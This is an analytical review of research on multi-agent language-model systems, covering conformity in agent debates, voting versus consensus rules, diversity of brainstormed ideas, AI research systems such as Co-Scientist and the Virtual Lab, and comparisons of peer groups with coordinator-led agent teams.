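Conformity is harder to measure than agreement, because an agent that adopts the majority's answer may have been persuaded by a good argument. Bertalanič and Fortuna count how often an agent adopts the most common answer from the previous round, which does not separate the two cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 73% in mathematics and 86% on MMLU. Comparing debating agents with agents that revise alone is more informative. On MMLU, average agreement ended at 90% among debating agents and 82% among agents revising alone, yet the debating group was less accurate, so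 the extra agreement did not reflect extra knowledge. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to separating persuasion from conformity. They held the answers fixed, varied only the reasoning, and found that the reasoning did have some influence.

Agents conform even when they see responses from only a few others. Qwen agents that saw two others' responses adopted the most common answer 69% of the time in mathematics, nearly as often as those that saw nine. On MMLU the rate rose from 77% with two others to 86% with nine. More varied first answers did not clearly reduce conformity. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the rate rose by 3.4 percentage points in mathematics and fell by 4.6 on MMLU.

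Agents also favoured the answer at the top of the list, where the program had put the answer from the agent that reported the highest confidence, but reported confidence is a poor guide to correctness. In the MMLU debates, Qwen agents reported 95% confidence on average and were right 60% of the time. Discussion made their confidence even less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as they were only 1.4 points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with 4.2 points for agents revising alone.

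Instructions can reduce conformity. Du and colleagues found that prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent draft a solution before reading any other, which raised scores by up to 3.3%. Another procedure, which restricted communication between drafts, raised them by up to 7.4%. Their agents otherwise readily accepted one another's answers. Under approval voting, which lets an agent endorse any number of answers, agents often endorsed all of them, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

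The effect of model size is unclear. In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5-32B, Bertalanič and Fortuna found the highest adoption rate of all, 95.4%, but Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which larger models were more independent of the answers they were shown. Both can be true, because the majority in a group of better models is more often right, so agreeing with it is more often justified.

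### Decision rules and fixed roles

A group also needs a rule for turning its discussion into one answer. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven rules. Three require the agents to agree on a solution, with thresholds from a simple majority to unanimity. The other four let the agents keep different solutions until they vote. The agreement rules scored 1.3 to 4.9 points higher on average on three knowledge tests, while voting scored higher on three reasoning tests, by 0.2, 13 and 26 points.

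The advice to seek agreement on facts and to vote on reasoning rests largely on two tests. The procedure also did not allow a vote until the third round. Groups that voted talked for 3.4 rounds on average and groups that sought agreement for 1.4, so the groups differed in how long they talked as well as in how they decided. When a text did not contain the answer to a question, requiring agreement worked better than voting, and stricter agreement worked better still, apparently because it is harder for several agents to agree on an invented answer than for one to produce it.

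Agents can also cross-check answers through fixed roles, without a conversation among equals. Pavlíček and colleagues tested one such procedure, called a Tribunal, on 300 factual claims. Two agents propose quotations that support or contradict each claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor judges what each quotation establishes without knowing what it is supposed to prove. The program then derives the verdict or abstains.

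All methods read the same passages and ran on the same model, Qwen 3.5 9B. A single judge was right on 186 claims, a vote of five readings on 196, and the Tribunal on only 164, although the Tribunal used nearly as many tokens as the vote. The Tribunal's definite verdicts were correct 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single judge's. It scored lower overall because it abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge got right. When the researchers used the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the judge's everywhere else, the combination was right on 195 claims, one fewer than the vote.

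Several checks can all pass the same mistake, as happened with the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The researchers had withheld the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, including one that mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing agents quoted this passage as a refutation. The program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, the auditor accepted that it undermined the claim, and the Tribunal declared the claim refuted. An auditor running on a larger model rejected the same quotation.

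### Groups of different models

Since copies of one model share many of their errors, mixing models should give agents more to correct. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed groups overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for groups of copies. But across 80 groups of three different models, debate averaged 88.4% accuracy, slightly below the 89.4% for a vote of nine answers from the same three models. The gap was almost the same on a second set of questions. Giving more weight to the votes of the more accurate models widened the gap.

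Some groups of weak and mid-level models beat their best member by ten points or more on knowledge tests, which makes mixing models attractive to anyone without access to a strong one. In those cases, the gain averaged 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting, so the advantage came from combining the models, and the conversation added nothing.

There were two exceptions. Groups of only strong models scored 0.4 points higher with debate than with a vote. Groups of five agents running on four models, with the weakest model used twice, scored 2.8 points higher with debate on MMLU, but not on the other tests. These effects are small, and among so many comparisons some would appear by chance.

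Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, are more positive about mixed groups. Their agents solved logic puzzles in which each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion they could change their verdicts on that character. At the end they voted, and another model broke any ties. This design shows at which step an agent went wrong and whether it had a valid reason to change its mind.

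Wu, Li and Li varied six factors and found that the models' reasoning ability and the group's diversity mattered most, while the order of discussion and the display of confidence scores made little difference. Pressure from the majority kept agents from correcting mistakes on their own, but successful groups overturned a wrong consensus, and agents improved most when they followed valid reasoning. None of the six comparisons compared debate with an equal number of separate answers, so the results can explain why one debating group does better than another, but they don't show whether a vote among separate answers would have done as well.

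The fact-checking experiment confirms that models from different developers can make the same mistakes. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a Google Gemma model with 31 billion were both wrong on 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The Qwen model's errors were more similar to Gemma's than to those of a smaller Qwen model. Anyone assembling a group of models would do better to test the candidates on similar questions and see where they disagree.

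### When debate beats voting

Chen and colleagues argue that debate underperforms because of the goals agents are given. Competing agents exaggerate and misrepresent evidence to win, while agents told to seek consensus drop important objections. In their alternative, each agent must supply evidence the other has missed, admit when the other is right, and look for weaknesses in its own case. A program checks the quotations, and then a judge decides. The judge means this is not quite a peer-to-peer dialogue, although replacing it with another model hardly changed the scores.

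They tested the procedure on finding mistakes in GPT-4's answers, which is close to what people want from cross-checking. Their main score combines the share of real mistakes that the agents find with the share of reported mistakes that are real, and gives more weight to the first. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the cooperative procedure scored 83.5, seeking consensus 82.1 and competitive debate 62.1. The better of the two models scored 81.0 alone. The cooperative procedure also beat repeated votes by both models on an equal budget. The voting score levelled off at about 82, even with 28 model calls per question.

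This is the best evidence that discussion can add something a vote cannot, but the effect is modest and depends on the scoring method. In a separate run that also reported a score that weighted both parts equally, cooperative debate reached 76.3, seeking consensus 76.1 and the better single model 74.9. The partner also matters, since GPT-4o-mini and a much weaker model scored 79.4 when they debated, less than GPT-4o-mini had scored alone.

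On school mathematics, cooperative debate between two small models did no better than repeated answers from the better model. On a harder mathematics competition, debate solved 20% of the problems at the largest budget and the single model solved 13%, a difference of two problems out of thirty. At smaller budgets, the single model did better. Debate may be better suited to finding faults in a text than to solving problems, since an agent can point to a specific flaw and the others can check it.

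### Stronger models and harder questions

The models in these experiments range from ones that run on a home computer to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None is a current frontier model. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because a frontier model answers nearly all the questions in common tests correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. On GPQA, where a single agent averaged 49%, they found that debate can fail to beat a vote even when there is plenty of room for improvement, though their results show this only for small models.

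The results for individual models are weak evidence that stronger models benefit more from debate. For three Qwen3.5 models, which were among the most accurate in the pool, debate scored 3 points above the vote on average across school mathematics, MMLU and common sense. But in five of those nine comparisons the vote also scored below a single answer, so the gap may reflect noise or a problem with the vote rather than a real advantage for debate. Gemma-4-26B, which was about as accurate as the Qwen models, showed no advantage for debate.

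Debate may also help stronger models less. Many of them already reason at length before they answer, which gives them the second attempt that accounted for most of the improvement in the small models. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that long individual reasoning followed by a vote was the most effective use of computation in their experiments. Stronger models may also share more of their errors, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found.

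The questions used in these experiments limit the conclusions as much as the models do. Nearly all of them are short and have one known answer, and every agent receives the same information. In theory, discussion should help most when agents know different things, so these conditions are unfavourable to it. The experiments are good evidence against asking several copies of a model to discuss an exam question, but much weaker evidence about agents that each hold part of the material, or that work for hours with tools and have to notice each other's mistakes.

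## Studies of brainstorming and research hypotheses

Unlike an exam question, the search for a new product or research hypothesis has no answer key. It benefits from a varied set of proposals that includes at least one very good one. In the 1950s, the advertising executive Alex Osborn argued that people find more ideas by brainstorming in a group than alone. Psychologists tested this claim over the following decades and mostly found that people come up with more ideas alone.

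Brainstorming studies usually compare a group that talks with the same number of people working alone. The experimenters pool the ideas of the people working alone and remove duplicates. The people working alone tend to produce more ideas. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe tested whether people in groups leave the work to others, fear what the others will think, or lose ideas while waiting for a turn to speak. Waiting had the largest effect. People who sat in separate rooms but could speak only while nobody else was speaking produced about as few ideas as a talking group.

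Agents don't have to wait for one another, because a program can have them all write at the same time. An agent that isn't writing does nothing, so it has no half-formed idea to forget. But an agent that has read another's proposal may write a variation on it, and agents tend to conform. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether the failures of human groups also occur in agents, which have no human psychology.

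Working apart may also help agents less than it helps people, because people have different memories and interests, whereas agents are often copies of one model.

### What counts as a better idea

Novelty is how much an idea differs from what already exists, and diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from each other. Feasibility is whether someone could carry an idea out. A research hypothesis can also be true or false, and only data or an experiment can settle which it is. A group may do well on one of these and badly on another.

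Researchers usually measure diversity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, give an example from their study of products for college students. An adjustable book holder and a laptop riser have similar embeddings because both are stands that make reading more comfortable. A strap that ties a water bottle to a backpack has a very different embedding from both. The similarity of two embeddings is usually between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical), and the diversity of a set is 1 minus the average similarity of all its pairs.

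Chen, Tong and colleagues mainly use the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set effectively contains. For *n* ideas, a program enters all the pairwise similarities in an *n* × *n* table *K*, computes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of *K*/*n*, and takes:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 for fifty identical proposals and 50 for fifty unrelated ones. If half the set repeats one idea and the other half repeats an unrelated idea, the score is 2. Proposals on the same topic always have a good deal in common, so the score can be low even when no proposal is a copy of another. If every pair among fifty proposals has a similarity of 0.815, for example, the score is only about 3.3. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that a group had three ideas, and the score is best used to compare sets of equal size. It does track human judgement. When five doctoral students judged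 which of two sets was more varied, their majority view matched the score in 87% of cases.

Terwiesch and colleagues got different results on different measures when they compared 200 product ideas that business students had submitted in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4. College-age raters found the students' ideas slightly more novel, scoring them at 41% of the maximum, against 36% to 37% for GPT-4's. But they were more willing to buy GPT-4's products, which made up 35 of the top 40. The difference in diversity was much larger than the difference in novelty, with an average similarity of 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 to 0.43 among GPT-4's. Most of this gap remained after a model had rewritten all the ideas, so writing style doesn't explain most of it.

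More variety did not always mean better products. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less people wanted to buy the product. Terwiesch and colleagues value diversity as a way to find a better top idea, not as a goal in itself.

### Why separate sessions are a weak baseline

The same researchers tested ways of getting more varied ideas from GPT-4o. None of these methods involved agents talking to each other. The table gives the diversity of 100 ideas from each.

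| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Separate sessions, one idea each | 0.452 |
| Sessions that each listed many ideas | 0.679 |
| Sessions with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| Sessions with a random design constraint | 0.735 |
| Sessions with a random persona | 0.757 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| Students | 0.773 |

Separate sessions, the nearest equivalent of people working alone, produced by far the least varied ideas. This is probably because a model writing a list can see its earlier entries and avoid repeating them, while copies in separate sessions keep producing the same ideas.

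The common practice of comparing a group of agents in conversation with the same number of isolated copies is therefore misleading. If the group produces more varied ideas, the agents may simply be avoiding repetition, which one agent can do by writing a list. A fairer test would compare the conversation with separate sessions that have different starting points. Personas such as a nursing student who works night shifts brought GPT-4o almost to the students' level without any messages between agents. The sonnets hardly helped, so the starting points probably have to differ in ways relevant to the task.

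Dialogue between agents should also be compared with simply asking a model for more ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the pool of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. Some of the students' ideas remained far from every GPT-4o idea.

Newer models don't necessarily produce more varied ideas. The reasoning model o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 0.495, well below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.680, because it kept proposing desk organisers.

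### More critics and more rounds

*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) tested whether criticism makes research ideas more varied. A GPT-4o-mini agent received ten papers drawn at random from a collection on one of seven topics and proposed five ideas. In most designs, the same model then criticised and revised the ideas. The researchers compared ten designs that varied the personas and the number of critics and rounds. They ran each design twenty times per topic, which gave 7,000 ideas.

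They measured diversity as the share of ideas left after a program removed near-duplicates (similarity above 0.8). To measure quality, they had GPT-4 compare each design's proposals with those from the baseline, which had one critic and one revision. The last column shows each design's share of the ten best-ranked proposals in that comparison, so 50% means it did as well as the baseline.

| Design | Not near-duplicates | Share of the top ten |
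|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 69% | Not reported |
| One critic, one revision (baseline) | 77% | – |
| Three critics, one revision | 80% | 41% |
| One critic, three rounds | 85% | 52% |
| One critic, four rounds | 86% | 48% |
| Critic with a specialist persona | 76% | 55% |
| Proposer with a specialist persona | 81% | 45% |

Criticism and repeated revision clearly reduced the number of near-duplicates. Going from one critic to three added only three points, and a fourth added nothing. The evidence on quality is much weaker. A specialist critic had the highest share of the top ten, at 55%, but across seven topics that is 38 or 39 of 70 places, and an even split would give 35. Ueda and colleagues conclude that varied critics make proposals more feasible, but they report only GPT-4's overall preference, not a separate score for feasibility, and no person or experiment checked the ideas.

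The dialogue also followed a fixed script in which critics worked independently, without answering each other, and the proposer alone decided what to change. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of feedback than about the effect of a conversation among equals.

### Groups that keep reaching the same proposal

Chen, Tong and colleagues studied something closer to a real discussion. Groups of agents, usually three, talked for several rounds about a topic in machine learning, and each session ended with one research proposal. Most tests used DeepSeek-V3. For each design, the researchers ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics, which gave 1,000 proposals. Their main measure shows how similar the final proposals are across the 50 groups given the same task, but it doesn't count the ideas that came up during the discussions.

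The researchers compared five kinds of group. Their main score pools the proposals on all 20 topics, so a design also scores higher if it treats different topics differently. The score within a single topic is more relevant to brainstorming, and it sometimes ranks the groups differently.

| Group | All topics pooled | Within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students as equals | 8.08 | 2.76 |
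| A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 |
| Researchers of mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| Senior researchers with no assigned roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 |

The paper gives two incompatible scores for how varied the proposals within a topic were when senior researchers had no assigned roles. The appendix on temperature reports 3.09, which would make this the most varied group, but a comparison with mixed models implies 1.66, which would make it the least varied. The higher score is more plausible, because new sessions at two other temperatures gave 3.39 and 3.45. Groups with a leader scored 2.79 at both of those temperatures. If these figures are right, groups of equals produced more varied proposals than groups with a leader.

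The transcripts suggest that this happened because collaborators stayed close to the leader's ideas. In one session on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the leader told one collaborator to discuss how to balance trying new actions with repeating successful ones, and the other to discuss scaling up. Both kept to their assignments, and the final proposal combined the leader's themes. In a session among students, one agent asked how to check a causal model when nobody knows the true causes, a problem no one had raised before. Collaborators' messages were more similar to the leader's opening than students' messages were to the first student's (0.63 against 0.44). Collaborators also opened with deferential phrases in about 61% of sessions with a leader, and openly disagreed in fewer than 1%. However, they wrote only 337 words per session, while the students wrote 1,203, so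 the sessions differed in the amount of discussion as well as in whether anyone had authority.

Seniority alone doesn't explain the loss of variety. When agents with senior and junior personas talked in groups without a leader, the senior ones scored slightly higher, at 3.02 against 2.89. Having a leader also doesn't explain why experts from different fields scored so low. Their neuroscience titles kept combining multi-scale modelling, changes in the connections between brain cells, and medical applications. Groups that must combine the same fields every time may keep finding the same overlap.

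Mixing models increased variety more clearly. Groups of student personas running on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40 for variety within a topic, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more varied on 19 of the 20 topics. But in the product study, pooling ideas from different companies' models also increased variety, even though those models had never exchanged messages.

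The group of experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals but received the highest marks for novelty. On a ten-point scale, their proposals scored 8.0 for novelty and 6.4 for workability, while the students' scored 6.5 and 8.0. A single proposal from the experts might look original, but a large set of them would be repetitive. DeepSeek-V3 gave these marks and had also written the proposals, and humans checked only the diversity measures.

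### Whether dense discussion is to blame

Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to agents drawing each other towards the same ideas. They recommend keeping agents independent, for instance by having them write alone before they talk. Some of their results support this: agents that wrote alone first began their sessions with more varied contributions, and small subgroups kept up more criticism later on.

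The scores of the final proposals count against having agents write alone first. Among senior personas, proposals scored 3.13 when every agent could read the whole conversation from the start and 2.67 when agents wrote alone first. Full visibility scored higher on all 20 topics. Among student personas, the scores were nearly equal (2.24 and 2.20). With GPT-5.1, full visibility scored 2.82, writing alone first 2.53, and the study's standard discussion 1.66, so separating agents at the start was better than the standard discussion but worse than full visibility. Copies of a model that begin alone may all write down the same idea, as GPT-4o did in separate sessions, and then spend the discussion refining it.

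The claim that larger groups use their agents inefficiently is also doubtful. The average score within a topic rose from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven, and it increased on 17 of the 20 topics. Chen, Tong and colleagues divide this score by the number of agents and report that the result falls from 1.03 to 0.47. But each session produced one proposal regardless of group size, so every score is calculated from 50 proposals. Dividing the score by the number of agents would make larger groups look inefficient even if each proposal were equally original.

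The findings of Ueda and colleagues are compatible with those of Chen, Tong and colleagues on diversity collapse. Both studies found that adding agents increased diversity slightly. The large gain in Ueda's experiment came from criticising and revising ideas that would otherwise have stayed close to the model's first attempt. The random papers gave each run different material, and the separate critics could not persuade each other to agree. Chen, Tong and colleagues compared groups that all held discussions, and required each group to merge its discussion into one proposal. They found that diversity within a session increased from round to round, but merging can discard alternatives even after a varied discussion.

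Added detail also affects the two measures differently. If a revision adds a specific method to each of two similar ideas, their similarity may fall below 0.8, so neither counts as a duplicate even though their central idea is the same. Revision can also reduce variety. Terwiesch and colleagues had a model make each of 100 ideas bolder, twice in a row. The resulting set had a diversity of only 0.575, and many of the products had acquired a scent. Applying the same general instruction to every idea can make them more alike, whereas a critic who responds to each idea's particular weakness may make them more different.

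### Personas and the order of work

In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of GPT-4.1 agents suggest how new technology could improve medical training. They compared pairs that worked separately, pairs that worked together, and pairs that worked separately for ten turns and then together for twenty. Some pairs had no special expertise, while others combined personas such as a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer.

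Talking to each other hardly changed how widely the agents' ideas were spread across themes. The researchers sorted the ideas into themes and calculated the entropy of each agent's contributions, which is higher when they are distributed more evenly over more themes. The two generalists averaged 2.95 when working separately and 2.99 when working together. The doctor and the engineer averaged 2.52 separately and 2.53 together.

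The generalists seem to have covered a wider range of topics than the experts, but part of that difference comes from the number of themes the researchers used. They used ten for the generalists and eight for the experts, and a perfectly even spread scores 3.32 with ten themes and 3 with eight.

The personas did affect what each agent wrote about. A program that grouped ideas by similarity could largely separate the doctor's from the engineer's, but did little better than chance with the generalists'. Conversation made the ideas of a dentist and a phone-software engineer harder to separate, because each took up the other's subjects. This shows that the agents exchanged ideas, but not that they produced more ideas together.

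Straub and colleagues favour separate work followed by discussion, because GPT-5 gave the resulting ideas the highest overall marks for novelty and depth. Depth included whether an idea was detailed and practical, so it partly covers feasibility. The study used only one question and no human ratings, so the result is suggestive at most. The graders also had personas, including a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer, and might have favoured ideas in the language of their own fields.

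### Research systems built around discussion

Complete research systems add literature searches, specialised software and sometimes laboratory work to the agents' conversation. These additions make the output more useful, but they also make it harder to tell what the conversation contributed.

*Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces VirSci, a simulated research community whose agents have the backgrounds and publication records of real scientists. A randomly chosen leader invites collaborators, favouring past co-authors but sometimes choosing strangers. Each invited agent can decline, or leave later if the topic doesn't interest it. The team members then take turns speaking. They can consult agents outside the team, and the leader summarises each round for the next. After the discussion, the agents search earlier papers and vote for the most novel of three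 ideas. They vote without access to the conversation, as in a blind review.

VirSci is fairly open in who may contribute, but a leader chooses the team and controls what it remembers. Su and colleagues measured how much its abstracts differed from papers published before a cut-off date, and used later papers to estimate how well the abstracts fitted research trends and how influential they might be. On average, VirSci scored 13.8% higher than a single-agent system on fit with trends and 44.1% higher on potential influence. These measures assess novelty and timeliness, not whether the hypotheses are true, and nobody carried out the proposed experiments.

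There is much stronger evidence that some of the hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist are right. *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a scientist sets a research goal and a supervisor agent distributes the work to specialised agents, which generate, review, rank and improve hypotheses. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs in a tournament, partly through simulated scientific debates, and the winners gain rating points, as in chess. The supervisor controls the procedure, including the debates, and the specialised agents don't choose whom to talk to.

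Laboratory tests supported several of the system's proposals. Some existing drugs that it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells, and some of its suggested targets for treating liver scarring showed promise in tissue grown from human cells. It also proposed an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread among bacteria that matched a laboratory's unpublished finding. The tests provide evidence that the proposals are correct, at least in cells and tissue. But human experts helped choose which drug candidates to test, and the tests did not include a matched set of hypotheses from a version without debates. The successes show that the whole process can find good hypotheses, but not whether a single agent with the same literature search and amount of computation would have found them too.

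*The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which discussions between agents led to physical molecules. A human researcher set the agenda, and a principal-investigator agent led a team of specialist agents and a critic. In team meetings, the principal investigator opened the discussion, the specialists and the critic spoke in turn, and the principal investigator drew the conclusions. Individual agents also worked on particular tasks, sometimes with the critic. The researchers could run the same meeting several times in parallel and have an agent merge the results, which combines discussion with independent attempts.

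The team had to adapt nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to newer variants of the coronavirus. It chose to modify four existing nanobodies and combined three established programs, which score protein sequences and predict structures, into a design procedure. The laboratory produced 92 designs, two of which bound better to recent variants while still binding to the original virus. This is direct evidence that the approach is feasible and that some of its predictions were correct. The agents' discussion shaped the procedure, but the specialised programs scored the molecules. Because all 92 designs came from the same procedure, the binding results can't show whether the meetings led to a better procedure than a single agent would have chosen.

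ASCollab, described in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), comes closest to a community of equals. Its agents explore large data sets without a fixed research question. They find potential collaborators, invite them and send them messages, so the pattern of contacts changes as the work goes on. They also review each other's findings under shared standards. In tests on data from cancer patients, the agents rediscovered known biological markers, extended known pathways and proposed new drug targets. Experts rated the findings, and the researchers examined quality, novelty and diversity together. An expert can recognise a rediscovery or judge whether a new target is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the new targets still need laboratory tests. There is therefore less evidence for the new hypotheses from ASCollab, the system with the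 freest conversation, than for those from the two systems led by a supervisor or a principal investigator. This difference may be due more to which teams had access to a laboratory than to any advantage of hierarchy.

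## Groups of equals compared with teams that have a coordinator

To test whether a coordinator helps, researchers have to give a group of equals and a team with a coordinator the same models, tools and budget, and vary only who directs the work. Kim and colleagues set out to do this on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that require many steps and tool use.

The experiment compared a single agent with a group of equals, a team led by a coordinator, a hybrid of that group and team, and agents that never communicate. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment covered 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement and a benchmark, and all used the same prompts and tools. Three equals talked for three rounds, and each could take up to three steps per round, such as running a search. A coordinator directed three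 workers for up to five rounds.

The tasks were 50 questions for a junior financial analyst, 100 questions that require information from several websites, 100 office chores such as managing e-mail and calendars, 100 objects to craft in the game Minecraft, 20 bug reports from real software projects, and 20 jobs done by typing commands at a terminal. The table gives the average over all models. The changes are relative, so +74.5% means groups of equals scored 60.9%, compared with 34.9% for one agent.

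| Task | One agent's score | Change with equals | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Game planning | 56.8% | −41.5% | −50.3% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Terminal tasks | 34.4% | about −6% | −19.2% |

(The last figure for equals is an average of the scores that Kim and colleagues list for each model. For planning, the main results give equals a score of 33.2%. A later passage gives 28.2%, which is the coordinator's score.)

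The kind of task mattered far more than whether a team had a coordinator. In financial analysis, teams of equals and coordinator-led teams both gained more than 25 percentage points and finished two points apart. Both lost more than 23 points in planning, where they finished five apart. Averaged over the six benchmarks, equals scored 46.1%, a single agent 45.5% and a coordinator-led team 44.0%.

Groups of equals outscored coordinator-led teams on four of the six benchmarks, but several of the differences are small. In software repair, nine models attempted 20 problems each, and single agents solved 94 of the 180, coordinator-led teams 91 and groups of equals 89. The ranking also changes from model to model. When Kim and colleagues later repeated the web-browsing test with three newer models, groups of equals scored higher than coordinator-led teams with Gemini 3 Pro (50% against 44%), lower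 with Gemini 3 Flash (40% against 48%) and the same with GPT-5.2 (48%). Both kinds of team beat a single agent with all three models.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Financial questions divide easily into parts. A single agent searched the news, company filings and other sources one at a time, and didn't cover enough of them. In a coordinator-led team, one agent read news about regulation, another read the filings, and a third studied the effects on the company's operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. Teams of equals improved on the single agent almost as much as the coordinator-led team did, although nobody assigned them their parts.

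Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite and crafted the wall. In a coordinator-led team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did any crafting. The team used part of its token budget on messages about a task that one agent could do in three steps.

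Difficulty alone doesn't account for the results. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and financial analysis (0.407) and planning (0.419) scored almost the same despite their opposite results. They attribute the difference to how strictly each step depends on the last. However, they based the scores partly on how badly groups had done on each benchmark, so the scores aren't an independent test of this explanation.

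If the explanation is right, a group of agents should be more useful for reading the literature of several fields than for working out a long proof. None of the six benchmarks involves generating new hypotheses, so this prediction is an extrapolation.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The benchmark averages fit this only roughly. Groups of equals beat the single agent on office tasks, where it scored 63%, and both kinds of group did worse than the single agent on terminal tasks, where it scored 34%. The individual models' results on software repair and terminal tasks fit better. In those results, groups of equals beat the single agent in five of the nine cases where it scored below 45%, and in only one of the nine where it scored 45% or more.

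Chance probably explains part of this pattern. Each of these scores comes from only 20 tasks, so some single agents will have scored low through bad luck, and almost any second attempt would then have looked like an improvement. The statistical support also weakened when the researchers accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark, with the p-value for the relevant term rising from 0.004 to 0.105. The 45% threshold is a good reason to try a single agent first, but it is not a firm boundary.

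### The cost of coordination

Groups of equals took almost as many turns as teams with a coordinator, where a turn is one cycle of reasoning and response. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, equals 26.1 and a coordinator-led team 27.7. Equals therefore took 263% more turns than a single agent, and coordinator-led teams took 285% more. Kim and colleagues describe these percentages in one place as extra tokens, but they calculated them from turns. Turns also increase faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to the results predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

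Kim and colleagues state that every arrangement used the same 4,800 tokens per task, but their efficiency figures contradict this. They report that a single agent achieved 2.8 times as many successes per token as a group of equals, with a similar success rate. This is possible only if the equals used nearly three times as many tokens. An equal budget would also have given a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a group of equals about 180, which would leave little room for reasoning.

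The budgets may therefore have differed, which would bias the comparison with a single agent in the groups' favour. The comparison between groups of equals and teams with a coordinator is more reliable, because both took similar numbers of turns and had similar success per token.

### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold among agents that never communicate, 7.8-fold among equals and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures are not multiples of a single agent's failure rate. A single agent failed more than half of the tasks on average, so even doubling its failure rate would take it above 100%.

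These trace-level figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on token counts from the agents' transcripts. The researchers measured failed tasks separately, by dividing a group's failure rate by a single agent's, and put that ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratio varies widely between tasks. In planning, groups of equals failed 66.8% of the time and a single agent 43.2%, a ratio of 1.55. In financial analysis the ratio was 0.60, so groups of equals failed much less often than a single agent.

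Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each configuration's score from properties of the model, the task and the group. Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict the score, either alone (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools, although its combination with the single agent's score reached p = 0.02. This was a weak test because the researchers used one amplification figure per arrangement for all six benchmarks. With only five values, the regression can hardly separate amplification from other differences between the arrangements.

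A coordinator seemed to catch slightly more mistakes. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1% with a coordinator and 11.5% among equals, and the rate at which agents lost track of earlier information was 8.3% with a coordinator and 11.2% among equals. The coordinator-led teams still did not score better overall.

Kim and colleagues did not have the separate agents vote, so the 17.2 figure is also not evidence against independent voting. For the same reason, their experiment can't show whether either kind of group would have beaten a majority vote.

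### Cursor's experience with equal coding agents

Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, tried both arrangements on much larger jobs, including building a web browser from scratch. Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that Cursor's agents at first had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file while using it, to prevent two agents from claiming the same task.

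Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or edited the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three (one to three in Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*) and spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the delays, but the agents still tended to make small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for hard problems or for the project as a whole.

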